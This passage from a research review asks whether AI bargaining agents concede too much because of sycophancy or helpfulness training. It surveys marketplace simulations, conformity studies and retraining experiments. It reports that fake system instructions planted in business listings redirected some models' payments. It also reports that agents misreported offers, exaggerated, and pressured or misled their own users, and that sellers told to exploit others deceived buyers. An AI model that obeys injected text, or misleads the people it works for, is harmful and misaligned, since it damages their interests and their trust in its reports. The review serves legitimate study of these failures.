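Stanford HAI describes a similar gap in simulated sales, where weaker sellers lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents. Neither result is strong evidence about helpfulness training. Developers trained both Opus and Haiku as assistants, and the two models differ in capability as well as in what they learned about pleasing people. Either a stronger tendency to please or weaker bargaining skill could explain why Haiku lost money to Opus.

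### Splitting the difference

In one sale in an all-Opus market, the buyer's agent, whose owner wanted it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, announced that it was looking for any kind of bike and had up to $100 to spend. Another agent asked about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. The buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65.

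Each side had conceded $10, which looks even-handed. But a rule of meeting halfway rewards whoever starts with the more extreme offer:

price = (seller's opening price + buyer's opening price) / 2

If the seller's agent had asked for $95 and the buyer's agent had still offered $55, the same rule would have set the price at $75. Each extra dollar in the asking price raises the final price by 50 cents, as long as the buyer's agent doesn't change its offer or leave. The seller's agent had some reason to ask for more, since the buyer's agent had just revealed its budget. Both agents may have given up money, the buyer's by disclosing its budget and the seller's by making little use of that information.

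People split the difference too, so the exchange isn't evidence of a habit unique to AI agents. It also doesn't show that a human seller would have got more for the bike. In one of the mixed markets, a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

It is also unclear whether the agents took each other for AIs or people. One offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that its human had let it buy a present for itself. The seller's agent replied enthusiastically that the balls would go to "a fellow Claude", and the sale went through. But in a negotiation over a day out with an employee's dog, an agent said its reply was slow because it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects it had slipped into playing a human on the internet. An all-AI market may therefore be a poor test of how agents treat counterparties they regard as machines.

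### Telling agents to bargain hard

Some participants in Project Deal wanted to come across as nice to their colleagues, while others told their agents to start low and negotiate hard. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and Anthropic found no significant difference in sale price after accounting for this. Aggressive instructions didn't significantly change the chance of a sale either, and aggressive buyers paid no less.

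The agents could follow instructions about style, as the cowboy example shows. Perhaps a line in a prompt cannot overcome a habit of conceding learned in training. Or hard bargaining may not have gotten better results, as we would expect from the MIT competition.

The trial may also have been too small to detect the effect. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, but Anthropic's reported p-value implies a 95% range from roughly $3.30 less to $4.50 more. That range includes a saving of $2.45, the same as the saving from using the better model. So the trial is weak evidence that instructions matter less than the model. Participants also chose their own instructions, and those who wanted aggressive agents may have differed in other ways.

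A later trial, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), allowed a better comparison. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. After a five-minute chat with its employee about what they liked to read, each AI agent went onto a trading floor to pitch that employee's book and haggle for another. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference than the instructions did.

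According to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Financial Times, agents told to be tough and unsparing did get slightly better results. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that ranked lower on their user's list so that every agent could get one.

Those agents made deliberate concessions in a market where no humans were bargaining, which fits the idea that helpfulness extends to other AI agents. But they were helping everyone in the market, rather than giving in to whoever had just made a request. The organisers wanted everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy, so an agent that knew this may have been doing what it thought the task required.

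Other poor swaps may have been mistakes about what people wanted. An agent with the wrong ranking can trade away the book its person wanted most for one it ranked higher. Each participant had also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good after such a short chat, and said the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their people.

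### Giving the agent its own user to talk to

In all these markets, the agents bargained without their principals. Each had its instructions but received new messages only from other agents. If a model tends to serve whoever is writing to it, it should be firmer with the counterparty when its own user joins the conversation, because it would then be trying to please the user too.

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had eight models play seven bargaining games, with the same model on both sides each time, for a total of 11,200 runs. In the baseline, both agents had only written descriptions of what their users wanted. In the main comparison, one agent had no such description and had to ask its user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, what they wanted in a private channel. It also needed the user's consent to close a deal.

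Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. They made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9, and in six of the seven games they conceded in smaller steps. The gains were largest when the two sides bargained over a single price (35.8%) or divided $100 (25.9%). Having a user made no significant difference to the payout in two games where the sides divided several kinds of items and could both gain by finding good trades.

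To find out what caused the gains, Pan and colleagues also tried users who took less part. They counted misconduct as well, such as misreporting an offer or inventing a reason to hurry:

| The agent's user | Change in payout | Misconduct towards the counterparty | Misconduct towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | 2.6% | – |
| Gives only passive replies | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Advises at the start, then is passive | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
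| Advises throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

The second row counts against the simplest version of the helpfulness view. An agent whose user answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you" still had someone to please, but it earned no more than an agent on its own. The extra earnings seem to have come from what the user told the agent. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an agent with a passive user may have known less about that user's wishes than an agent working from a written description.

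Part of the gain may have come from a second opinion, since the simulated user was a fairly capable model and some weaker agents may have relied on its judgment. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0%, while GPT-5.6 Terra, in effect advised by a copy of itself, gained 9.6%. Claude Sonnet 5's gain of 1.7% was not statistically significant. The user could also veto a bad deal, a check that an agent working alone did not have.

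Having a user sometimes made agents firmer than the user wanted. In one run, the user described a price as a strong target and told the agent not to treat it as a minimum, but the agent told the counterparty that the price was non-negotiable. This kind of exaggeration rose from about 3% to 17% of runs, but it was only weakly related to how much the agents earned.

Other agents pressured their own users. One urged its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The agent seems to have prioritized reaching an agreement over saving its user money. Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in half of its runs, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. This behaviour had no measurable relationship with payouts.

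The experiment shows that an agent's firmness towards another AI agent can change a good deal while the model stays the same. It can't show whether the agent would have been softer with a human, because both bargainers were always AI agents and the researchers did not vary how they described the counterparty.

### Tournaments between models

When a model bargains with a copy of itself, as in the main experiment by Liang and Xu, the two sides' tendencies to concede largely cancel out. A tournament that pairs every model with every other model avoids this problem.

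Yale University publicised an analysis in December 2026 that seems to describe such a tournament. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that the analysis covered five leading models and examined which did better when two agents bargained. Yale's announcement did not name the models or the winner.

The analysis is probably the one in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, which also covers 15,000 negotiations between five models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. All were well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model bargained over prices as both buyer and seller against all five, including itself, with an average of 600 negotiations for each of the 25 pairings.

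With this many pairings, researchers can distinguish a model that concedes to every opponent from one that does badly only against some. They can also check whether a model concedes more as a seller, the role closest to serving a customer. But because every opponent is an AI, the tournament can't show whether a model that keeps 40% of the surplus on average would keep 30% or 50% against people.

### Changing only what the agent is told about the other side

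Research comparing AI agents with people usually looks at which of them bargains better. Mecalux's *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, an article from a warehouse-technology company, quotes researchers who found AI agents more inclined than people to reach an agreement. They attributed this to a short-sighted view that any agreement is better than none, and the article suggests that RLHF may contribute. Even if this is right, an agent could be more willing to settle than a person and still treat human and AI counterparties alike.

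The TERMS-Bench experiments come closer to the question, because warm messages from a program led the models to concede too much. The experiments don't show whether the models would have conceded more to a person.

A direct test would change only one sentence in the selling agent's instructions. Half the sellers would read that the buyer is a person, and the other half that the buyer is an AI agent. The same program would play the buyer each time, with the same hidden limit and the same rules for making offers. Any consistent difference in the seller's share would come from that sentence.

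The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary. For the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power, a rough rule is:

runs per label ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

If the seller's share has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 400 runs per label, or 800 in total. That is only about 7% of the 11,200 runs in the experiment on user presence.

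The wording of the label matters because an AI buyer usually spends a person's money, so a seller's agent that wanted to be kind to people would have a reason to go easy on both kinds of buyer. Researchers could test for this motive by adding a third version in which the AI buyer trades for itself. They should also tell the agent what the buyer will do if there is no deal. Otherwise the agent might concede more to a person because it expects people to walk away sooner.

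An agent may not believe the label, either. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that its simulated customers weren't real, and a seller's agent might likewise suspect that a supposed human is a program. Asking the agent after the bargaining ends whom it thought it was dealing with would help.

The format of the messages might also trigger the habit. If a buyer's offers arrive as user messages, as in Albayaydh and Zhao's code, a model could correctly identify the buyer as an AI agent and still treat its offers as requests.

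Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some reason to think that agents may yield to other agents as they do to people. It reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a prompt and return a result, but have more trouble treating each other as lasting peers with their own goals. Bargaining requires treating the counterparty as such a peer, and an agent that handles a counterparty's bid as a prompt may simply comply with it.

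Researchers could test this by delivering the same offers either as user messages or as tool output. Two labels and two formats would make four conditions, so 400 runs of each would total 1,600. If the agents conceded more when offers arrived as user messages, whatever the label, that would point to a habit from chat training. If neither the label nor the format made a difference, the agents might have a general habit of pleasing others, or they might just be poor bargainers. Telling the agents the buyer's true limit would help separate these explanations, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7 in TERMS-Bench.

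Developers may soon decide more deliberately how their agents treat one another. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers protect a client's interests while still reaching fair outcomes, and that it is studying norms for negotiations between models. The company is weighing how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of an AI counterparty. Anthropic declined to comment. If it trains such norms into its models, a test comparing how they treat counterparties labeled human or AI would measure the company's policy as well as any habit the models learned from human raters.

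## Whether agents accept false claims and first offers from other agents

An agent that treats a counterparty's messages as requests might also believe the counterparty's claims and accept its first offer. Claudius believed an employee's unproven claim about a vote, and GPT-5.1 paid unreliable suppliers in advance in Vending-Bench 2. Deference could explain both cases, but an agent that doesn't check claims or compare offers from anyone would behave the same way.

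These explanations lead to different predictions. If agents defer to sellers, those that accept first offers should also tend to believe false claims, and they should do both less often when there is no seller to please. If agents simply fail to check claims and compare offers, they should make the same mistakes with a web page as with another agent.

### A market of buyers and sellers

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested both behaviours in a simulated market they built at Microsoft. Customers' agents search a catalogue, message businesses and pay. Businesses' agents answer questions and send order proposals. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The businesses are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The search results don't give prices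 or extras, so the customer's agent has to ask.

Each purchase gets a score:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer required and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. If a customer requires outdoor seating and requests a meal that costs $15 on average, the meal's value is $30. An agent that buys it for $13 at a restaurant with outdoor seating scores $17. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the agent scores −$13, because the purchase doesn't meet the request. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores over all purchases.

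Most agents could do the basic task. When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare.

### False claims and planted instructions

To test gullibility, the researchers put manipulative text into some businesses' descriptions. Some descriptions used ordinary dishonest marketing: invented awards, made-up reviews, and warnings that rival restaurants might be unsafe. Others contained fake system instructions telling the buyer's agent to choose that business. A harsher version added a fake emergency and accusations against competitors.

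In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected by manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted well, though the harsher planted instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse, and planted instructions often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business. False claims about awards and popularity were enough to win extra payments from the two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Microsoft's post about the study names Sonnet 4 as the model that resisted all manipulation, but the post's chart shows Sonnet 4.5.

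Developers had trained all these models as assistants, so assistant training alone doesn't make an agent believe a seller. The resistance may come from developers specifically training models to ignore instructions hidden in text, rather than from better judgment.

Sales claims that work about equally often can differ widely in how much extra they lead a buyer to pay. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence of sales talk to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of sales talk each led models to choose the promoted product at least 95% of the time, but the price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

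Paying more for a best-seller can be reasonable, since popularity can be a sign of quality. But models paid one of the largest premiums for a product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two sentences state the same fact, so a model that pays extra for the friendlier wording has failed to compare two numbers rather than believed a false claim.

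### The first offer

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the order in which proposals arrived affected the agent's choice. If order made no difference, each of three equally good proposals would win about a third of the time. Microsoft published these results:

| Buyer's model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
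| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

In the restaurant and contractor markets, agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replies first. The advantage was smaller with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal about 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%).

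The bias is clear, but its exact size is uncertain because each row of the table probably rests on only 15 purchases. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth. If Sonnet 4.5 had made one more purchase from the third business instead of the first, its 14-to-1 ratio would have been 13 to 2.

Position in the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. These models stopped looking once they had an acceptable offer, rather than favoring whichever business came first in the list.

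Stopping costs nothing if all the offers are the same. But suppose each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 and $20. An agent that waits for n offers and takes the cheapest can expect to pay:

expected price = $10 + $10 / (n + 1)

An agent that takes the first offer would pay $15, and one that waits for three would pay $12.50. Waiting therefore saves $2.50 a purchase, minus any loss the delay causes the customer. The agents in the experiment had instructions to find the lowest price that met every requirement, so they had a clear reason to wait. If most buyers' agents behave this way, a business can gain more by replying faster than by lowering its prices.

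### More results, worse purchases

AI agents could in theory consider far more options than a person would. Yet when Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, welfare fell for every model they tested. The figures for Gemini and GPT-4.1 are based on Microsoft's rounded totals:

| Buyer's model | Fall in welfare | Messages per customer, with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
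| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 10–15 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 44% | about 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 21% | over 110 |
| GPT-4.1 | about 8% | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5–10 |

Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose early proposals they then accepted. Accepting early can't fully explain the losses, because GPT-4o took the first proposal every time in Microsoft's table and lost the least here. Choosing the wrong businesses to contact probably did more damage. Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted, which is hard to explain as eagerness to please. Gemini's results show that contacting every business didn't solve the problem either.

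### Why resisting lies and waiting for offers come apart

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly every false claim and planted instruction, but it almost always took the first proposal. If a general habit of deferring to sellers made models accept both false claims and first offers, we would expect the two behaviours to occur together. Sonnet 4.5's results are therefore good evidence against that version of the sycophancy explanation.

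A narrower version of the claim is still consistent with the evidence. A model may have learned to be suspicious only of things that look like attacks, such as a warning about a rival's food, and not of ordinary order proposals. Claudius similarly refused dangerous requests but granted discounts. The false claims also appeared in descriptions, while the proposals came as messages from another agent, which are closer to the requests that assistants learn to satisfy.

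Training could also lead agents to accept the first suitable offer because they have learned to complete the user's task, rather than to please sellers. If developers reward an agent for completing a purchase that meets the user's request, without checking what else was available, buying the first suitable meal earns as much reward as finding the cheapest one.

Bansal and colleagues found the bias in both proprietary and open models, so they conclude that it is "not merely a training artifact" and may be a deeper limitation in how models handle decisions that unfold over time. Their finding is evidence against the bias coming from one company's training methods. But every model they tested had been through post-training, so the bias could still come from something all the developers do. Repeating the test on saved versions of a model, as Yao and colleagues did with quiz questions, could distinguish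 between these explanations.

One study suggests that further training can change this behaviour. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives sample negotiations in which a seller's agent faced three buyers. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer who made the highest opening offer, $10.50, and who could pay up to $25.40. It never discovered that another buyer could pay $40.11. After reinforcement learning, it tried its list price of $34.99 on all three buyers before settling on one. This suggests that the bias isn't a fixed limit of language models, but it doesn't show that earlier training created it.

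### Stopping early with no seller to please

Agents also stop early in online shops, where they read pages and click buttons without a seller's agent talking to them. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents in web shops that steered them towards certain products. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the hardest tasks, it never went past the first of 88 pages of results, and it bought a product that met the requirements but was worse than the best one available. The cause can't be deference to another agent, but it could be a habit of finishing quickly.

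The behaviour also varies between models and settings. In an example from *MemoryArena* (2026), GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable moisturiser it opened, for $19.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash looked at several and found a better match for $13.45.

So Sonnet 4.5 can compare products in a shop, even though it rarely compared proposals in Microsoft's market. It may yield more readily when another agent makes the offer. It may also find comparison easier when all the options are already on the screen, since in the market it had to wait for messages that might never come. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by delivering all three proposals together. If the agent only had trouble waiting, it would then choose the best one.

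Failing to compare offers seems to be at least partly a lack of ability. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models are less influenced by the order of answers in multiple-choice questions, and that asking for step-by-step thinking reduces the effect in almost all models. However, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on page one even at high reasoning effort, so more reasoning doesn't always lead to a wider search.

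### Newer models at the bargaining table

Microsoft's later *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested newer models as buyers of a single product. It scores the buyer's agent separately on the share of the surplus it wins and on diligence, which is the proportion of its decisions that match those of a simple program. The program gathers information first, opens with an offer that favours the buyer, and concedes only when better options have run out. The seller always opens above the buyer's limit, so an agent that accepts the first offer pays more than the product is worth to its user.

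GPT-4.1 got a poor deal through careless bargaining in 95% of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained carefully but still got poor deals in roughly 90% of them. Every model's average score was at or near zero. In the earlier example with a $40 surplus, a score of zero means the buyer paid its full limit of $80.

The newer models were therefore much less careless but did not get better prices. Microsoft interprets this as a gap in ability, but a habit of giving way under pressure could also cause it. Telling the models to pursue the best possible outcome for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12, about $5 of the $40 surplus, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

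Gemini 3 Flash was the seller in every negotiation. When it was also the buyer, the buyer won almost none of the surplus, even though the seller was using less reasoning effort. The same model took nearly the whole surplus as the seller, so its poor result as the buyer can't be explained just by a general tendency to concede. Something about being the buyer, or about hearing the other side's price first, must have made a large difference.

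Newer models still believe other agents too readily. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents that lacked information mostly scored between 2.3 and 2.7 on a credulity scale from 0 to 4, slightly above the neutral midpoint.

Agents at first seem much more credulous in a larger market. In *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 100 agents traded second-hand goods for 30 simulated days, then the model under test ran 20 of them for another week. With ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than claimed. When the sellers were instructed to exploit other traders, this rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. The share of all deals that went through fell only from 86% to 83%.

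But under the exploitative instructions, buyers had inspected the item before 356 of the 370 bad deals went through. The simulated inspection returned the quality value stored with the seller's listing, so it may only have repeated the seller's claim. These figures are therefore better evidence of sellers' dishonesty than of buyers' gullibility. The deals that agents closed before any inspection or before the delivery date are better evidence of carelessness. Under ordinary instructions, this happened 88 times in 1,457 agreed deals.

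### Dropping a correct answer when other agents disagree

Deference is easier to study with questions that have a right answer, because researchers can tell when an agent has given up a correct position. Many experiments with such questions use multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates between ten copies of a small open model. In the worst case, agents adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time. The debates were no more accurate than having each agent review its own work, and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame RLHF for teaching models to agree, but they didn't compare models with and without it.

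Agents sometimes change their answers without any influence from other agents. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o agents on questions on which five agents had disagreed. Asking an agent to reconsider, without showing it any other answers, changed its answer 37% of the time. Agents that kept their answer when asked to reconsider then adopted a peer's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing their peers' answers. Giving way was often the right decision, as with concessions on price: of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

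Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether agents were deferring to anyone at all. A model answered a question, then read six lines asserting the same wrong answer, then answered again. Hu and Qu varied who, if anyone, appeared to be making the assertion:

| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
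| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer, from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer, from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect came from the repeated text. Attributing the text to experts added about 13 percentage points, while attributing it to ordinary people added nothing. This is strong evidence that not every change of answer is deference, at least for the six small open models tested.

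Who is speaking can still matter. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) comes close to directly testing whether models treat people and AI agents differently, using quiz questions instead of prices. Twelve open models saw seven participants give the same wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants and 11.8% when they were labelled as human. The human and unlabelled rates were not significantly different. If the models had mainly learned to please people, they should have followed the humans most. Asking the models to reason first cut the unlabelled rate to 6.7%.

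Some evidence also suggests that agents go along with a majority without being persuaded. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three scripted peers then gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Depending on the model, 8% to 90% of agents switched to the peers' answer. In three of the four models, the internal activity of agents that switched still clearly represented the country behind their original answer, in this example Spain. These agents seem to have kept a fact that contradicted what they said, which fits deference better than persuasion. But Ni and Zou caution that representing a fact isn't the same as believing it, and the agents also represented the country behind the wrong answer.

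Larger models can also give way. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed to other participants' answers, mainly when those answers were close to their own and hardly at all when they were far away. If bargaining works similarly, a counterparty may get more from a series of small requests than from one large one.

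The most direct evidence on post-training suggests that RLHF is not the source of this kind of conformity. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four open models and found that the tuned version followed a wrong majority less often in every case. The difference was large for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and small for the other two, which conformed little to begin with. Together with the results from Yao and colleagues, this suggests that post-training could make a buyer's agent less likely to believe a false claim but more likely to back down when a seller simply says no.

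## Whether changing the training changes how much agents concede

Changing a model's training and measuring how the prices it accepts change is a more direct test of how post-training affects bargaining than shop trials and quiz questions, which give only indirect evidence.

### The test that would settle it

Researchers would start with three copies of one base model. The first would get no further training. The second would get the preference training that chat assistants usually get, and the third would get that training without the extra reward for sycophancy. All three would bargain over the same items, with the same prompt and the same counterparty. The counterparty should be a program with fixed rules, as in TERMS-Bench, not another copy of the model.

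The comparison between the second and third copies matters most. In the earlier example, an extra point for agreeing raised a model's agreement with a user's mistake from 20% to about 40%. For the third copy, developers would deduct that point, which would keep agreement at 20%. They would do this only in ordinary conversations with users, so the third copy would learn no more about bargaining than the second. If the third copy then kept 45% of the surplus as a seller and the second kept 35%, the best explanation would be that sycophancy learned with users carries over to counterparties. If both kept 35%, sycophancy would probably not be the cause of the concessions.

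Nobody seems to have run this test in full. Several studies have run parts of it, mostly with questions or simple games instead of prices.

### Base models and assistants

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These are the averages across the three models:

| Behaviour | Base model | After example answers | After preference tuning | Final model |
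|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user disputes it | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Spares the user's feelings when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference tuning increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on example answers had a much larger effect on opinions and advice. The ideal test therefore needs a fourth copy trained only on example answers. Without it, researchers might blame human raters for a habit the model picked up from the examples.

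The first row seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues, who found that post-training made models more likely to abandon an answer after a bare objection. But the base models in the first row's study may have been deferring to a claim, because the simulated users proposed a wrong answer and defended it with arguments and citations. A customer can apply both kinds of pressure, by objecting "that's too much" or by claiming that another shop charges $50.

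In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using games where models could help or exploit one another. They tested seven families of open models as base models, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. In one game, each of three players decided every round whether to help the other two at its own expense. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, the base models helped about 54% of the time, the models trained on examples 14%, and the fully trained models 10%.

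The post-trained models also cooperated less than the base models, on average, in the five other games with two options. If post-training taught models to be generous to everyone, we would expect the opposite. But the base models paid about equally often whatever the costs and benefits, so some of them may have been choosing almost at random. The players were also copies of the same model, and nobody asked them for anything, so the games were unlikely to reveal a habit of granting requests.

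How often a model cooperates may not predict much about how it bargains. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models that cooperated 70% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when they bargained. Cooperation varied more with the company that made the model than with the model's size or generation, so training probably matters. In a game where two players each claim a share of a sum and get nothing if their claims exceed the total, Anthropic's models claimed only 32–41%, while OpenAI's newest models claimed more.

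Assistants don't accept every offer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Albayaydh and Zhao note that in several studies, models rejected low offers, as people do, unless they were told to pursue only their own gain.

One existing dataset could answer part of the question. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, gave 120 base models and their assistant versions the histories of games that people had played, including price negotiations. At each of about 10,000 decisions, they recorded the probability each model assigned to the person accepting the offer or cooperating. The base models' probabilities matched what people did more closely than the assistant versions' did in 213 of 235 comparisons.

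The match was measured as a correlation, which wouldn't change if an assistant gave every offer a 20-point higher chance of acceptance than its base model did, so the published result doesn't show which version was more likely to accept. Comparing their average probabilities on identical offers would show this, but a model's prediction of what a person will do may differ from what it would do itself.

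### Turning agreement down inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. They compare its internal activity when it agrees and when it disagrees, find the direction in which the two differ, and add or subtract that direction while the model runs. If subtracting a sycophancy direction made an AI seller hold its price, that would be good evidence that sycophancy had caused the concessions.

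Finding a direction that changes only sycophancy is difficult. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reported that sycophantic agreement, justified agreement and flattery could be controlled separately in three models. But the direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) represented agreement in general, and steering with it reduced agreement with correct statements by 30% when prompts were neutrally worded. A seller steered this way might refuse a bad offer only because it had become more likely to refuse any offer, so experimenters would have to check that it still accepted good ones.

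A related test would be to make a model warmer or more agreeable and see whether it concedes more. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites earlier work that found a correlation of up to 0.87 between the agreeableness of the persona a model adopted and its sycophancy. That makes an effect on bargaining plausible, but the correlation concerns what models say to users, not the prices they charge customers.

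The closest experiment used the prisoner's dilemma. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found a direction inside a small Llama model that could move its chance of cooperating from 0% to 92.5%. The base model already had the underlying tendency to cooperate, and instruction tuning only modified it. This is evidence that the tendency did not originate in post-training.

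But the tendency depended on the wording of the prompt. Three larger models always cooperated when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but only 36–52% of the time when the same options were called "Circle" and "Square". A reaction to the word "cooperate" may have little to do with why a seller accepts $54.

### Training agents for profit

Retraining studies use real haggling over prices, though they start from models that are already assistants. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters on 802 Amazon products. The seller ran on the same original model, and software stopped it from selling below cost. Each completed deal earned the buyer:

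reward = (buyer's limit − price) / |buyer's limit − seller's cost|

When a deal could benefit both sides, the buyer's reward was its share of the surplus. The buyer earned nothing if the two sides failed to agree, and an offer above its price limit ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. For some products the seller's cost was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer also had to learn when to walk away.

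The buyer began by offering nearly its full limit, but in the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open much lower. Between rounds 12 and 20 its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away, and its average reward stopped rising. It then raised its opening offers slightly, and the number of deals recovered. From round 30 to round 60 it lowered its opening offers again, but this time it argued longer and more persuasively, and it still closed about 90% of the possible deals.

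The researchers then tested it on 128 new products:

| Buyer | Possible deals reached | Buyer's share of surplus in completed deals | Offers above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before profit training | 73% | 24% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-30B after profit training | 92% | 84% | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92% | 44% | 0.00% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91% | 37% | 0.20% |

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the trained buyer. The advantage also held against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller that the buyer had not been trained against. The trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer, although it closed fewer deals (75% against 91%). When the seller pleaded desperately for a higher price, the trained buyer kept 70% of the surplus, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer.

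*Used Car Salesbots?* trained sellers as well as buyers, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each round, the buyer and seller each named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus.

In the conditions they were trained in, trained buyers lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus, and trained sellers raised it by 35–47%. With the $40 surplus from the earlier example, a trained buyer would pay about $18 less, and a trained seller would receive about $14–$19 more. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

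Training therefore greatly changes how much agents concede. These effects are much larger than those of the instructions in Project Deal and Project Swap, though those projects used different models and markets.

### Skill and deference

Profit training rewards anything that increases the agent's share, whether by conceding less or by bargaining more skilfully, so we can't tell from a successful retraining why the original agent conceded too easily.

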